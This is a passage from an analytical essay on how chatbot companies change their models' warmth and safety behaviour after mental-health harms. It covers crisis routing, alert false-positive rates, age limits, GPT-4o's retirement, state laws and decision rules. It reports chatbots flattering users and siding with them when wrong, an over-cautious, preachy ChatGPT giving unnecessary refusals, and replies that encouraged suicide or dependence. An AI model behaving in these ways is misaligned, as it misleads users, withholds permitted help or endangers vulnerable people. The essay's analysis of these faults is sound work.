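Isley and colleagues found that the way a reply is worded also affects how people rate it. They showed 200 people pairs of replies that both told someone they were in the wrong, one of them rewritten to be more receptive. Readers rated the receptive versions of blunt human comments 1.5 points higher on a 7-point scale. The preference was just as strong among readers who agreed that the person was in the wrong, so sympathy with that person's case does not explain it. Rewriting chatbot replies, which were already fairly receptive, raised ratings by only 0.13 points. In Cheng's studies, agreement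 raised ratings by between 0.46 and 0.90 points on a similar scale. The comparison is rough, partly because Isley's readers were judging advice to strangers, while Cheng's were imagining or discussing disputes of their own.

The experiments suggest that courtesy and understanding have value of their own, but that a chatbot with both still loses some appeal when it stops taking the user's side. Some people who mourned GPT-4o may have missed its agreement as much as its tone. A company that removes only sycophancy should therefore expect complaints about coldness, and those complaints won't prove that it also removed warmth.

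A company could also make the opposite mistake, because common tests of sycophancy count some kinds of warmth as a fault. When Isley's group rewrote human comments to be more receptive, the comments' verdicts stayed the same in 98% of cases, but the comments scored as markedly more sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) explains that this is hard to avoid because validating a feeling or paraphrasing a worry can be good support in one conversation and sycophancy in another. A company that trained its chatbot to score well on such a test could end up with the cold reply to the birthday message and record it as an improvement in honesty.

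## Choosing what to change, for whom, and how to announce it

Most faults visible in a transcript can be fixed in ways that affect far fewer people than making the chatbot's personality colder would. The table lists a company's main options from narrowest to broadest, along with the part of the antidepressant story that each one risks repeating.

| Option | Who is affected | What it could prevent | How it fails | What it could repeat |
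|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better replies in crises | Users who mention suicide, delusions or dependence on the chatbot | Dangerous replies and missed referrals | People hide their distress, or get a good reply and still find no help | The FDA advised close monitoring, but visits hardly increased. |
| Sending risky conversations to another model | Anyone whose messages a detector flags | Bad replies from a model with weaker safeguards | It interrupts people who are not at risk | Diagnoses fell, perhaps because some families stopped raising the subject. |
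| Alerts to parents or contacts | Flagged users with a linked account | A crisis that nobody else knows about | Users confide less, or the alert never comes | Parents heard that there was danger but often not what to do. |
| Age limits | Minors, and adults mistaken for minors | Harm to the youngest users | Minors get around the limit or move to another app | Use also fell among young adults, whom the first box did not cover. |
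| Settings for warmth | Users who change them | Unwanted warmth, or unwanted coldness | The most dependent users choose the warmest setting | Families made their own choices, often with half the information. |
| A cooler default | Everyone | Reliance among users whom no detector finds | Many people lose something and few are safer | Most of those who went without drugs were adults outside the warning. |
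| Withdrawing a model | Everyone who uses it | All harm specific to that model | Users rebuild it or go elsewhere | Other care did not make up for the lost prescriptions. |

OpenAI has tried some form of each of the seven since August 2025. Several overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate, but the order of events shows which changes users resisted and which the company reversed.

### Better replies in a crisis

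OpenAI's clearest attempt at a narrow fix was its October 3, 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's. In one example OpenAI published, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to real people. The chatbot discourages reliance but stays friendly, saying that it is glad the user enjoys their talks, but that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them."

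The company estimated that replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards were 65% less common in real use than with the August version of GPT-5. On difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, its automatic grader passed 97% of the new model's replies, up from 50%, a 94% drop in failures. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on such conversations found only 42% fewer bad answers. The two comparisons used different older models, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the grader passed some replies clinicians would have faulted. The clinicians also disagreed with each other about roughly one reply in four.

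All these figures describe what the chatbot wrote. They don't show whether more people called a hotline or told a friend, and a better reply may change nothing for someone who can't find a therapist.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI tried in May 2026 to catch risks that build up over several conversations. When a user shows signs of serious danger, a separate model writes short factual notes that ChatGPT can use for a limited time. On hard test cases, safe replies about suicide and self-harm rose by 39%, but OpenAI did not give the rates before and after.

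OpenAI also checked whether the notes made ordinary conversations worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. This is the right kind of check for a narrow fix because it tests for unintended effects elsewhere. But user preference is a weak test of quality, since users also seemed to like the flattering update of April 2025 before its release.

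### Sending risky conversations to another model

A company can leave a popular model unchanged and use another for the most dangerous moments. On September 2, 2025, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends more time thinking before it answers. In the company's tests, these models had followed safety rules more consistently. The switch would happen whichever model the user had chosen.

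By late September, users who had chosen GPT-4o were complaining about its replies. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the company had begun testing the system, which covered "sensitive and emotional topics," a much broader category than acute distress. He said ChatGPT switched models one message at a time and would name the active model when asked (Willison, 2025). A user who didn't know to ask could therefore tell ChatGPT something painful and get an answer in an unfamiliar voice, with no explanation.

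Switching to a different model when users raise painful subjects could teach them to avoid those subjects. The same may have happened in clinics after the antidepressant warnings, when fewer young people were diagnosed with depression. There is no evidence yet of how many ChatGPT users reacted this way. A visible note saying that a different model is answering, and why, would at least remove the suspicion that the chatbot has turned against them.

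### How many alarms are false

Switching models and alerting parents both depend on software that picks out people in danger. Because serious danger is rare, most of the software's alarms can be false even if it is right about nearly everyone. Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million users:

- 1,500 are at risk. The detector flags 1,350 of them and misses 150.
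- 998,500 are not at risk. The detector flags 9,985 of them.
- It flags 11,335 people in all, and 9,985 of those, or about 88%, are not at risk.

This detector classifies 99% of users correctly, yet nearly nine in ten of its alarms are false. With 800 million weekly users, it would wrongly flag about 8 million people a week. The two error rates are hypothetical, but OpenAI describes the same problem in its own system and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

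A company can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger signs of danger, but it will then miss more people at risk. If a stricter detector caught 60% of people at risk and wrongly flagged only 0.05% of everyone else, about 36% of its alarms would be false, and it would miss 600 people at risk instead of 150.

The better setting depends on what happens after an alarm. If the chatbot only asks how the user is feeling and mentions a hotline, a false alarm does little harm, and someone who is sad but in no danger may welcome the question. A message to a teenager's parents could damage the family's trust, so it needs much stronger evidence.

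### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Alerts can bring in someone who knows the user, which a chatbot's reply can't do. The parental controls that OpenAI announced in September 2025 let parents link their account to their teenager's (minimum age 13), turn off features such as memory, and be notified if the system detects that the teenager is in acute distress.

In May 2026 the company extended alerts to adults who ask for them (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). A user names another adult, who must accept the role. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify that person and suggests ways to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case, which the company aims to do within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without details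 from the chat, and a link to advice on how to talk about it.

Human review removes many false alarms, but not all. In the example above, if reviewers dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, they would still send about 500 mistaken alerts for every 1,215 correct ones, and 285 of the 1,500 people at risk would go unnoticed. They would also have to read more than 11,000 cases for every million users. Making the feature optional reduces that work but leaves out people who have nobody to name, who may be the ones who rely on the chatbot most.

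Alerts can also fail to arrive. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* mentions a test in which two of four linked parent accounts got no warning about deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but parents who expect a warning may assume nothing is wrong when they don't get one.

### Age limits

Character.AI went much further than OpenAI in restricting young users. On October 29, 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited those chats to two hours a day and gradually lowered the limit. It also promised other ways for teenagers to use the characters, such as making videos and stories (Fortune, 2025). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the ban as in force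 from November 25.

The ban could prevent any harm that comes from long private conversations, including harm the company's tests would miss. It also took those conversations away from teenagers who were having them safely. For the ban to succeed, the company had to know who was under 18, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the planned age checks the day after the announcement. A teenager could pass as an adult or switch to an app with no such limit. By October 2026 Character.AI was bankrupt (Harrison Dupré, 2026), so it may never report what happened to the users it excluded.

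OpenAI kept serving teenagers but gave them a different version of ChatGPT. By October 2025 it was sending users it identified as under 18 to a version with more protections (OpenAI, 2025). In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. This removes the kind of closeness that seems most likely to encourage reliance, while teenagers can still get help with homework or a bad day. Constantin (2026) reports that the company enrolls every user it can detect as a minor. Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers will get the same version.

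Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, because blanket bans and age verification could cut children off from useful tools. The antidepressant evidence partly supports this argument, since many young people who went without the drugs seem to have received no other treatment. But trials showed that antidepressants have a modest benefit, and companion characters have not been through comparable trials, so a company has less reason to assume that teenagers would lose something valuable without them.

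### A cooler default and settings for warmth

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health, and that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports that Altman also said the company had mitigated the serious problems and could safely relax most of the restrictions.

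Altman directly admitted a harm spread across many people, but he gave no figures, and OpenAI sells subscriptions, so it has a commercial reason to want a more enjoyable product. His claim that the serious problems were under control also went beyond the evidence. The results OpenAI published two weeks later covered its chatbot's replies, not how users were doing.

The excess caution was also hard to remove. In January 2026, three months after Altman's statement, OpenAI said it was still working to reduce unnecessary refusals and replies that were "overly cautious or preachy." A company can change a system prompt in minutes, but if it makes its chatbot less warm for everyone, it should not count on restoring the old manner quickly.

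Settings let a company avoid choosing one level of warmth for everyone. Altman promised that ChatGPT would act like a friend if the user wanted it to, and OpenAI added the Warmth setting in December.

People choose the settings they enjoy, which may not be the ones that are good for them. Someone who is withdrawing from friends will probably pick the warmest style. Most users may never open the menu, so the default still matters most. A setting is safest when it changes only the tone. If "More warmth" also made the chatbot agree more, or suggest calling a friend less often, the users who chose it would lose protection without knowing it.

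### Withdrawing a model

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and moved everyone to the new model without warning. Users filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum with complaints, and three days later Altman said GPT-4o would come back, though only paying subscribers got it back. He also called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that users depended on in their work (Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*).

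In late October, Altman said GPT-4o was harming some users but would stay available to paying adults for now. OpenAI announced its retirement on January 29, 2026, and withdrew it from ChatGPT on February 13. Publicly, the company cited its newer models and the 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o each day. According to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished, people briefed on the decision said another reason was that the company had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

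The 0.1% figure may understate the loss. By then, GPT-4o was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. The figure therefore counts only people willing to do both, and leaves out anyone who missed the model but could not afford a subscription. Estimates of the number of people this represents also vary. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at about 100,000, based on 100 million daily users, while the Journal says it could be hundreds of thousands.

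A small group can still have a lot at stake. One user told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, but the plaintiffs' lawyers thought OpenAI should have acted sooner. Both could be right about different people, and a usage figure can't show whether the benefit or the harm was larger.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions over GPT-4o's retirement. Some users built their own versions through OpenAI's programming interface, which lets outside developers run its models and where the company had left GPT-4o available for the time being. These users probably lost ChatGPT's other protections, including the switch to a safer model when they were in distress. Those who moved to a newer version should have received fewer dangerous replies, if the clinicians' ratings hold in ordinary use. The withdrawal may therefore have made most GPT-4o users somewhat safer but left the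 most attached ones with less protection than before.

Anthropic has also retired models that people were fond of. In May 2025 it announced that it would retire three Claude 3 models and shut off access about two months later, according to Platformer. About 200 people held a mock funeral for them in San Francisco. Anthropic has since promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could then bring a model back if removing it turned out to do harm, but users wouldn't have access in the meantime. Anthropic's test for well-being is whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on the model. This test doesn't assume that every attached user needs treatment, but outsiders will find it harder to check than a rule about hours of use or users' ages.

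### What the law requires

A company's choices are narrower than they were in 2025, especially for minors. California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. That definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. According to the text of the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a company must:

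- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human;
- have a procedure, and publish its details, for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to an AI;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from those minors;
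- disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors;
- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals it made.

People injured by a violation of the law can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not regulate warmth or flattery. Its notice about minors resembles a boxed warning without advice. The yearly count of referrals will measure how often chatbots suggested help, but not how many people received it.

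By September 2026, 12 states had passed such laws. Those in California, New York and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Oregon requires a further step, based on clinical practice, when someone keeps expressing such thoughts after the chatbot has offered a referral. New York's law was in effect by November 2025, when the state's governor reminded companies to comply (WSHU, 2025).

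Newer laws regulate personality directly. California's Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, replaces SB 243's rules for minors, and most of its requirements begin on July 1, 2027. Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). When talking with children, a chatbot must not claim to have emotions, simulate romantic interest, encourage them to rely on it for emotional support, or flatter them more than the context warrants. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child gets at most one hour per session and two hours a day.

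Adam's Law also requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a substantially modified chatbot. But the text that CalMatters (2026) reproduces defines the relevant harms as those "caused by the child's use of a companion chatbot." Harm from a cold reply that overlooks a child's distress might count, but the loneliness of a child who stops using the chatbot after an update probably would not. The assessment could therefore miss the kind of loss that made the antidepressant warnings controversial.

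New York went further in October 2026, with a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 features that companies may not offer minors, including flattery, any suggestion that the chatbot feels human emotions, replies framed as its personal opinions, and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Companies must apply the same limits to anyone they have not confirmed is an adult through an approved method. The law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

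Some of these rules could make a chatbot less safe. The warm and honest reply to the user whose friend forgot her birthday began with "I'm so sorry" and then gave the chatbot's opinion of the friendship. If she were 16, a cautious lawyer might recommend the cold version. New York's text also bars a chatbot from using personal or health information from an earlier session, with no exception for safety. If a teenager mentioned suicide on Monday, it might be illegal to use OpenAI's safety notes on Tuesday. California's law exempts information needed to keep a child safe.

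The courts or New York's attorney general may read the rules more leniently. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, making it unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behavior begins (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)).

### How to announce a change

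Companies have given users very different amounts of time to prepare:

| Change | Notice | Help with the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude 3 models shut off, summer 2025 | About two months | Newer Claude models |
| GPT-4o replaced, August 2025 | None | None at first; restored for subscribers after protests |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | 27 days | A shrinking daily limit, and other activities with the characters |
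| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | 15 days | Friendlier styles and a Warmth setting in newer models |

Platformer argues that people deserve at least several months' notice, except when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Longer notice lets users try the new version while the old one is still available, save important conversations and tell a friend or therapist what is happening, but it also keeps a possibly harmful model in use. A company can reduce this conflict by making different parts of the change at different times. It should correct a reply that encourages suicide the same day, but a less affectionate tone can wait until users have had time to adjust.

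Character.AI's shrinking limit resembles how doctors taper patients off an antidepressant. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody has shown that tapering chatbot use reduces distress. But a shrinking limit gives people a reason to look for other company while they can still use the chatbot. Timing matters too. Many GPT-4o users took its retirement on the day before Valentine's Day as a cruel joke, which OpenAI could have avoided by choosing another date.

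A company also has to decide how much to say about its reasons. OpenAI staff worked on how to present GPT-4o's retirement respectfully, and the company's help page acknowledged that the change could feel "frustrating or disappointing." But the announcement left out the concern about harm that officials had raised internally. This omission avoided frightening people, but it left users unable to judge whether the concern applied to them and made it easier to believe that the company was only saving money.

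Being frank need not cause alarm if the company describes the fault, says how common it is in absolute numbers and tells people what to do. News stories about the antidepressant warnings often dropped the advice on monitoring, so the advice belongs in the first sentence, where a reporter shortening the announcement is most likely to keep it. A notice might read:

> You can still talk to ChatGPT about anything, including thoughts of suicide, and it will help you reach someone who can support you. From March 1 it will disagree with you more often, because the current version sometimes tells people they are right when they aren't. You can try the new version now and switch back until June 1.

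Without the first sentence, a frightened user might conclude that confiding in a chatbot is dangerous and then confide in nobody. The wording doesn't label users as addicted or tell them to stop, because either could shame people who have become dependent into hiding it. The company also has to keep the promises in the notice. Altman's assurance in October 2025 that GPT-4o would stay "at least for now" was technically true, but subscribers who relied on it lost the model less than four months later.

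## Weighing rare deaths against small losses to many

A broad change to a chatbot's personality, such as making it less warm by default, might save a few lives while making conversations slightly worse for millions of people.

The company can compare rare deaths with small losses to many people by calculating the expected value of the change. It lists the possible results, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the products. Results as different as a death and a dull evening need a common unit, and health economists often use years of healthy life. They count a year in which someone's life is 10% worse as a loss of a tenth of a healthy year.

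### The break-even point

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has 100 million users and that making it less warm would prevent 50 suicides a year. If each of those people lived for another 50 years, the change would gain 50 × 50 = 2,500 life-years annually. Divided among 100 million users, that is 0.000025 years each, or about 13 minutes. The losses would cancel out this gain if the average user lost the equivalent of 13 minutes of healthy life a year, such as by spending 26 minutes at half the usual quality of life.

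The losses need not be equal across users. If only 1 user in 100 lost anything, each affected user would have to lose about 22 hours a year to cancel the gain. If some lonely users spend three hours with the chatbot every evening, and the change makes those hours 5% worse, each would lose the equivalent of about 2.3 days a year. The losses of 400,000 such users, 0.4% of the total, would cancel the gain from the 50 lives saved.

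No study can determine whether the average user's loss from a cooler chatbot is more or less than 13 minutes a year. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit from warmth after four weeks, but 13 minutes is 0.0025% of a year, far less than any trial could detect. The average user might even gain from a cooler chatbot, for example by spending more time with friends.

### Deaths that nobody reports

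The calculation so far assumes that the change prevents 50 suicides and causes none. But some users might lose support that had been keeping them alive. At the national base rate, about 14,000 of the 100 million users would die by suicide each year. If losing support raised that number by 0.5%, 70 more people would die. The change would then cause 20 more deaths than it prevented, even if nobody else minded it.

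The effect could also go the other way. If warmth itself had been raising the rate by deepening people's isolation, removing it might prevent another 70 deaths. One equation covers all these cases:

net life-years gained = 50 × (50 − r × 14,000) − 100,000,000 × q

Here r is the proportional change in suicides apart from the 50, and q is the average user's yearly loss, in years.

| Effect on other suicides | Net deaths prevented per year | Life-years gained before counting small losses | Break-even loss per user |
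|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% fall | 120 | 6,000 | 32 minutes |
| No effect | 50 | 2,500 | 13 minutes |
| 0.36% rise | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| 0.5% rise | −20 | −1,000 | None; users would have to gain 5 minutes each |

The answer depends mostly on r, which nobody has measured. A rise of 0.36% would cancel the 50 lives saved, and chance alone often moves a yearly count of 14,000 by 100 or more. The available reports can't be used to estimate r. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) counts 11 suicides linked to chatbots since March 2023, alongside accounts of people who found ChatGPT helpful in a crisis. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 self-selected accounts from people who believed that a chatbot had contributed to mental health harms. It uses these accounts because no surveillance data existed, and it does not try to estimate how common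 the harms were.

If a company thought a 0.5% rise and a 0.5% fall were equally likely, it could treat them as cancelling out and return to the 13-minute figure. That would be a reasonable way to handle ignorance, but it wouldn't be evidence that the effect is small.

### Objections to adding up

Some philosophers reject this kind of sum. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that we should compare people's complaints one at a time. In his example, a worker trapped in a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought they should free him no matter how many people are watching, because no single viewer's disappointment comes close to the worker's pain. By the same reasoning, no number of 13-minute losses could outweigh a death.

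Almost every useful activity carries some risk of killing someone, so if a rare death always outweighed any number of small benefits, nobody could drive to the shops. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, imagine a drug that greatly relieves arthritis pain but causes a fatal heart attack in 1 of every 100,000 users. They then lower the risk to 1 in 10 million, and argue that at some level it becomes worth taking, even for a drug that only partly clears up acne. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later remark that the part of his book containing his own answer "seemed to me least satisfactory."

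It also matters whether one compares complaints before or after anyone dies. If the risk in the example were equal for everyone, each user would have a 1 in 2 million chance each year of dying because of the chatbot's warmth, and so would also have only a small complaint. But the risk is probably concentrated, which an average over 100 million people hides. If all 50 deaths occurred among 150,000 users in serious distress, each of them would face a risk of 1 in 3,000. Warmth would have to give each of them the equivalent of six days of healthy life a year to be worth that risk.

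Some philosophers take a middle position, in which small losses can add up only if each is serious enough to compare with the harm on the other side. A long depression might count against a death, but a duller evening would not. The 70 possible extra deaths still count under both this view and Scanlon's, because those people would lose as much as the 50 whom the change would save.

Another objection is that a company is more responsible for harm its product causes than for help it withholds. Viscusi and Zeckhauser represent this idea with a number, w, which is the weight given to a death a drug causes relative to a death it could have prevented. If w is 1.5, a patient would be barely willing to take a drug with a 15% chance of saving them and a 10% chance of killing them, because 10 × 1.5 = 15.

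In the chatbot example, the company would compare 50 × w deaths caused by warmth with 70 deaths caused by its absence. It would make the change if w were above 1.4, although 20 more people would die. Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer to set w at 1, which gives each patient the best chance of staying alive.

Their argument works best when the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit. Zeckhauser's wife had advanced breast cancer, and her doctors were reluctant to offer a bone marrow transplant because the procedure killed 4% of patients. When pressed, they guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so the couple chose the transplant. A chatbot company chooses for other people, and a warm chatbot may harm one user while comforting another, which is a reason to give the harm some extra weight.

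But it isn't obvious which deaths the company would be causing. People tend to see changing the status quo as an action and keeping it as an omission, according to Ritov and Garcia (2022). On that view, the company would be more responsible for deaths that followed a cooler update than for deaths under the old version. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI take the opposite view and treat the chatbot's replies as the company's own conduct. A company that has encouraged people to rely on its chatbot also bears some responsibility for what happens when it takes that support away. If the extra weight applies both to deaths after the update and to deaths under the old version, it cancels out.

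Children and people in crisis deserve special protection because they are less able to judge the risk and have more to lose. Counting life-years already gives extra weight to the young, but not to a 40-year-old in crisis. A company could count harm to these users more heavily, but it would still need to know which change would help them.

The best available evidence on what people at risk want from a chatbot is *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care, and the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. Participants widely reported benefits, but those who had thought about suicide in the past year described more reliance and more harmful chatbot behavior than the others.

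Participants ranked honesty above warmth, which suggests that a company could reduce flattery without taking away what they value most. However, the more severe their condition, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis. The people who most need protection may therefore be the most likely to avoid a chatbot that escalates. The survey included only people who had used AI for support, so it can't show how they would have fared without it.

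### Identified and statistical lives

Most people find a death much more moving when they know who died. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, Schelling (1968) imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, and predicted that a great many strangers would mail money to save her, an identified life. He expected few people to give anything to save statistical lives, such as those of the unknown patients who would die if hospitals declined for lack of a sales tax, causing "a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths."

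Changing a chatbot after a publicized death cannot help the person who died. It can save only future users, who are as anonymous as the users it might harm. A transcript from someone like Adam Raine is worth studying closely because it can reveal a fault that threatens others. But it doesn't justify giving more weight to a future death that follows a warm reply than to one that follows a loss of support.

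Whether the person at risk can be identified matters more when the company can still prevent the harm. A user who describes a plan for suicide in a live conversation is an identifiable person at high risk. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person has a stronger claim to help than a stranger who will suffer the same harm later. If they do, that would support spending heavily on crisis replies, but not making the chatbot colder for everyone.

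Favoring identified people can also cause deaths. Ritov and Garcia describe people as more reluctant to reassign a ventilator when they know the name of the patient using it, even though someone else might benefit more.

### The incentives of companies and regulators

Drug regulators have long been blamed more for approving harmful drugs than for failing to approve useful ones. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, as saying that he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug. He said hearings that criticized its approvals were too frequent to count. Patients harmed by an approved drug can testify, but a patient who dies waiting for a drug that would have helped may never have heard of it.

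Fear of blame can delay even a drug that officials believe is safe. In the early 1980s, an FDA team was ready to recommend approval of a new form of insulin after four months, when reviews averaged more than two and a half years. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, he worried that such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

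These accounts come from critics who want faster approvals, and the imbalance is smaller than they suggest. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval*, a report to a House subcommittee, faulted the agency for taking an average of 20 months to approve drugs. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested against the FDA, and two weeks later it announced a faster process for HIV drugs. In February 2026, a Senate committee held a hearing on FDA delays, *From Regulator to Roadblock*. Critics also fault the FDA for moving too fast. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes complaints that the drug industry's influence had let unsafe medicines reach the market and stay there.

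Delay attracts blame when the people waiting know what they are missing and can organize. GPT-4o's users knew what they had lost, and their organized protests brought the model back in August 2025. A teenager who gets a curt reply and never confides in a chatbot again doesn't know what help they missed and has no group to protest with.

For a chatbot company, lawsuits create the same imbalance, since someone who missed out on comfort rarely has a legal claim. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe an experiment that shows how liability can distort decisions. In it, 91 state judges imagined running a drug company and chose between two drugs. The old one was known to kill 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but experts' estimates ranged from zero to 1 in 50,000. Although the new drug was probably safer, 57% of the judges chose the old one, mostly because they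 thought a known risk would bring less liability.

Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, predict that fear of lawsuits will lead chatbot companies to refer users to a crisis line at any mention of distress or end the conversation. They argue that such responses can cause shame and discourage people from confiding, and suggest that lawmakers consider shielding companies from liability. The risk is plausible, but shielding companies would also weaken one of the few pressures on them to fix dangerous replies, and Miers and Yeh do not estimate which effect would be larger.

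Companies may also learn less from lawsuits than they should. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that companies settle many of these cases to keep their names out of headlines about suicide. A settlement compensates the family but does not establish whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

Commercial incentives, by contrast, favor warmth. Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025) reports criticism that OpenAI put engagement ahead of the safety of vulnerable users. Commercial incentives and the fear of lawsuits affect different conversations, so they don't simply offset each other. Lawsuits focus on what a chatbot writes when someone mentions suicide, while revenue depends on how it talks the rest of the time. A company that followed both incentives could produce a chatbot that encourages attachment in ordinary conversations but becomes abrupt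 when the user is in danger.

### Rules for deciding without the missing number

The choice of decision rule hardly matters for some changes. Correcting a reply that encourages suicide could prevent deaths and has almost no downside, so it is justified under any sensible rule. The choice matters more for broad changes in tone, which could increase or decrease suicides.

The invented example can show where they part. To keep it simple, ignore the small losses and suppose there are only two possibilities:

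| Decision | Suicides per year if support was protecting users | Suicides per year if warmth was raising the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the warm version | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Make it cooler | 14,020 | 13,880 |

The strict precautionary principle forbids anything that might be dangerous until someone shows it is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that inaction carries risks too, so the principle forbids every option. A more usable version, called maximin, chooses the option with the least bad worst case. Here that means keeping the warm version, whose worst case is 14,000 deaths rather than 14,020, although after a publicized death most people would probably expect caution to mean withdrawing it.

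Maximin gives no weight to the chance of saving 120 lives, however likely that is. Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* makes a stronger case for maximin when an outcome could be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability, as with some risks of climate change, but a difference of 20 deaths in 14,000 doesn't fit that description.

The **expected value** rule favors making the chatbot less warm if the chance that warmth was raising the suicide rate is above 1 in 7, because a 1 in 7 chance of preventing 120 deaths balances a 6 in 7 chance of causing 20. It therefore gives a different answer from maximin whenever the larger benefit is likely enough. Its weakness is that two reasonable people could put the chance at 5% and 30%, and no available evidence would show which was right.

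**Minimax regret.** Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, recommends a rule that doesn't need this probability. Regret is the gap between the result of a decision and the best result the company could have achieved had it known the truth. Making the chatbot cooler for everyone risks a regret of 20 deaths, and keeping it warm for everyone risks 120. The company can lower the maximum by dividing its users at random:

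share given the cooler version = 120 ÷ (120 + 20) = 86%

With this split, the regret is about 17 deaths whichever possibility is true. Minimax regret differs from expected value most clearly when a company thinks warmth is probably harmless. At a 10% chance of harm, maximizing expected value would leave everyone with the warm version, while minimax regret would still move most users to the cooler one.

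Manski answers the objection that similar users would be treated differently by pointing out that everyone has the same chance of getting each version. That defense is reasonable when the company doesn't know which version is better, but it would not justify leaving some users with a reply already known to be dangerous. Dividing users between versions also produces evidence, so the company can change the shares as it learns. An earlier paper, *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, proposed letting manufacturers sell a new drug to a limited share of patients while long-term trials continued.

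**Reversible steps.** Viscusi and Zeckhauser show why being able to change course is valuable. Suppose a patient will be treated twice. One treatment works half the time. The other is new, and its success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every rate equally likely. Starting with the new treatment and switching if it fails gives an average of about 1.08 successes, compared with 1 from using the familiar treatment twice. Starting with the new treatment does better because a success is a reason to continue with it, while a failure affects only one round.

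This favors trying a cooler tone, which the company can reverse, over deleting a model, even if deletion looks slightly better at first. But the company gets little of this benefit unless it tracks whether the first step worked. A patient knows whether a treatment failed, while a chatbot company may never learn that a former user died. Even if it does, reversing the change can't bring that person back.

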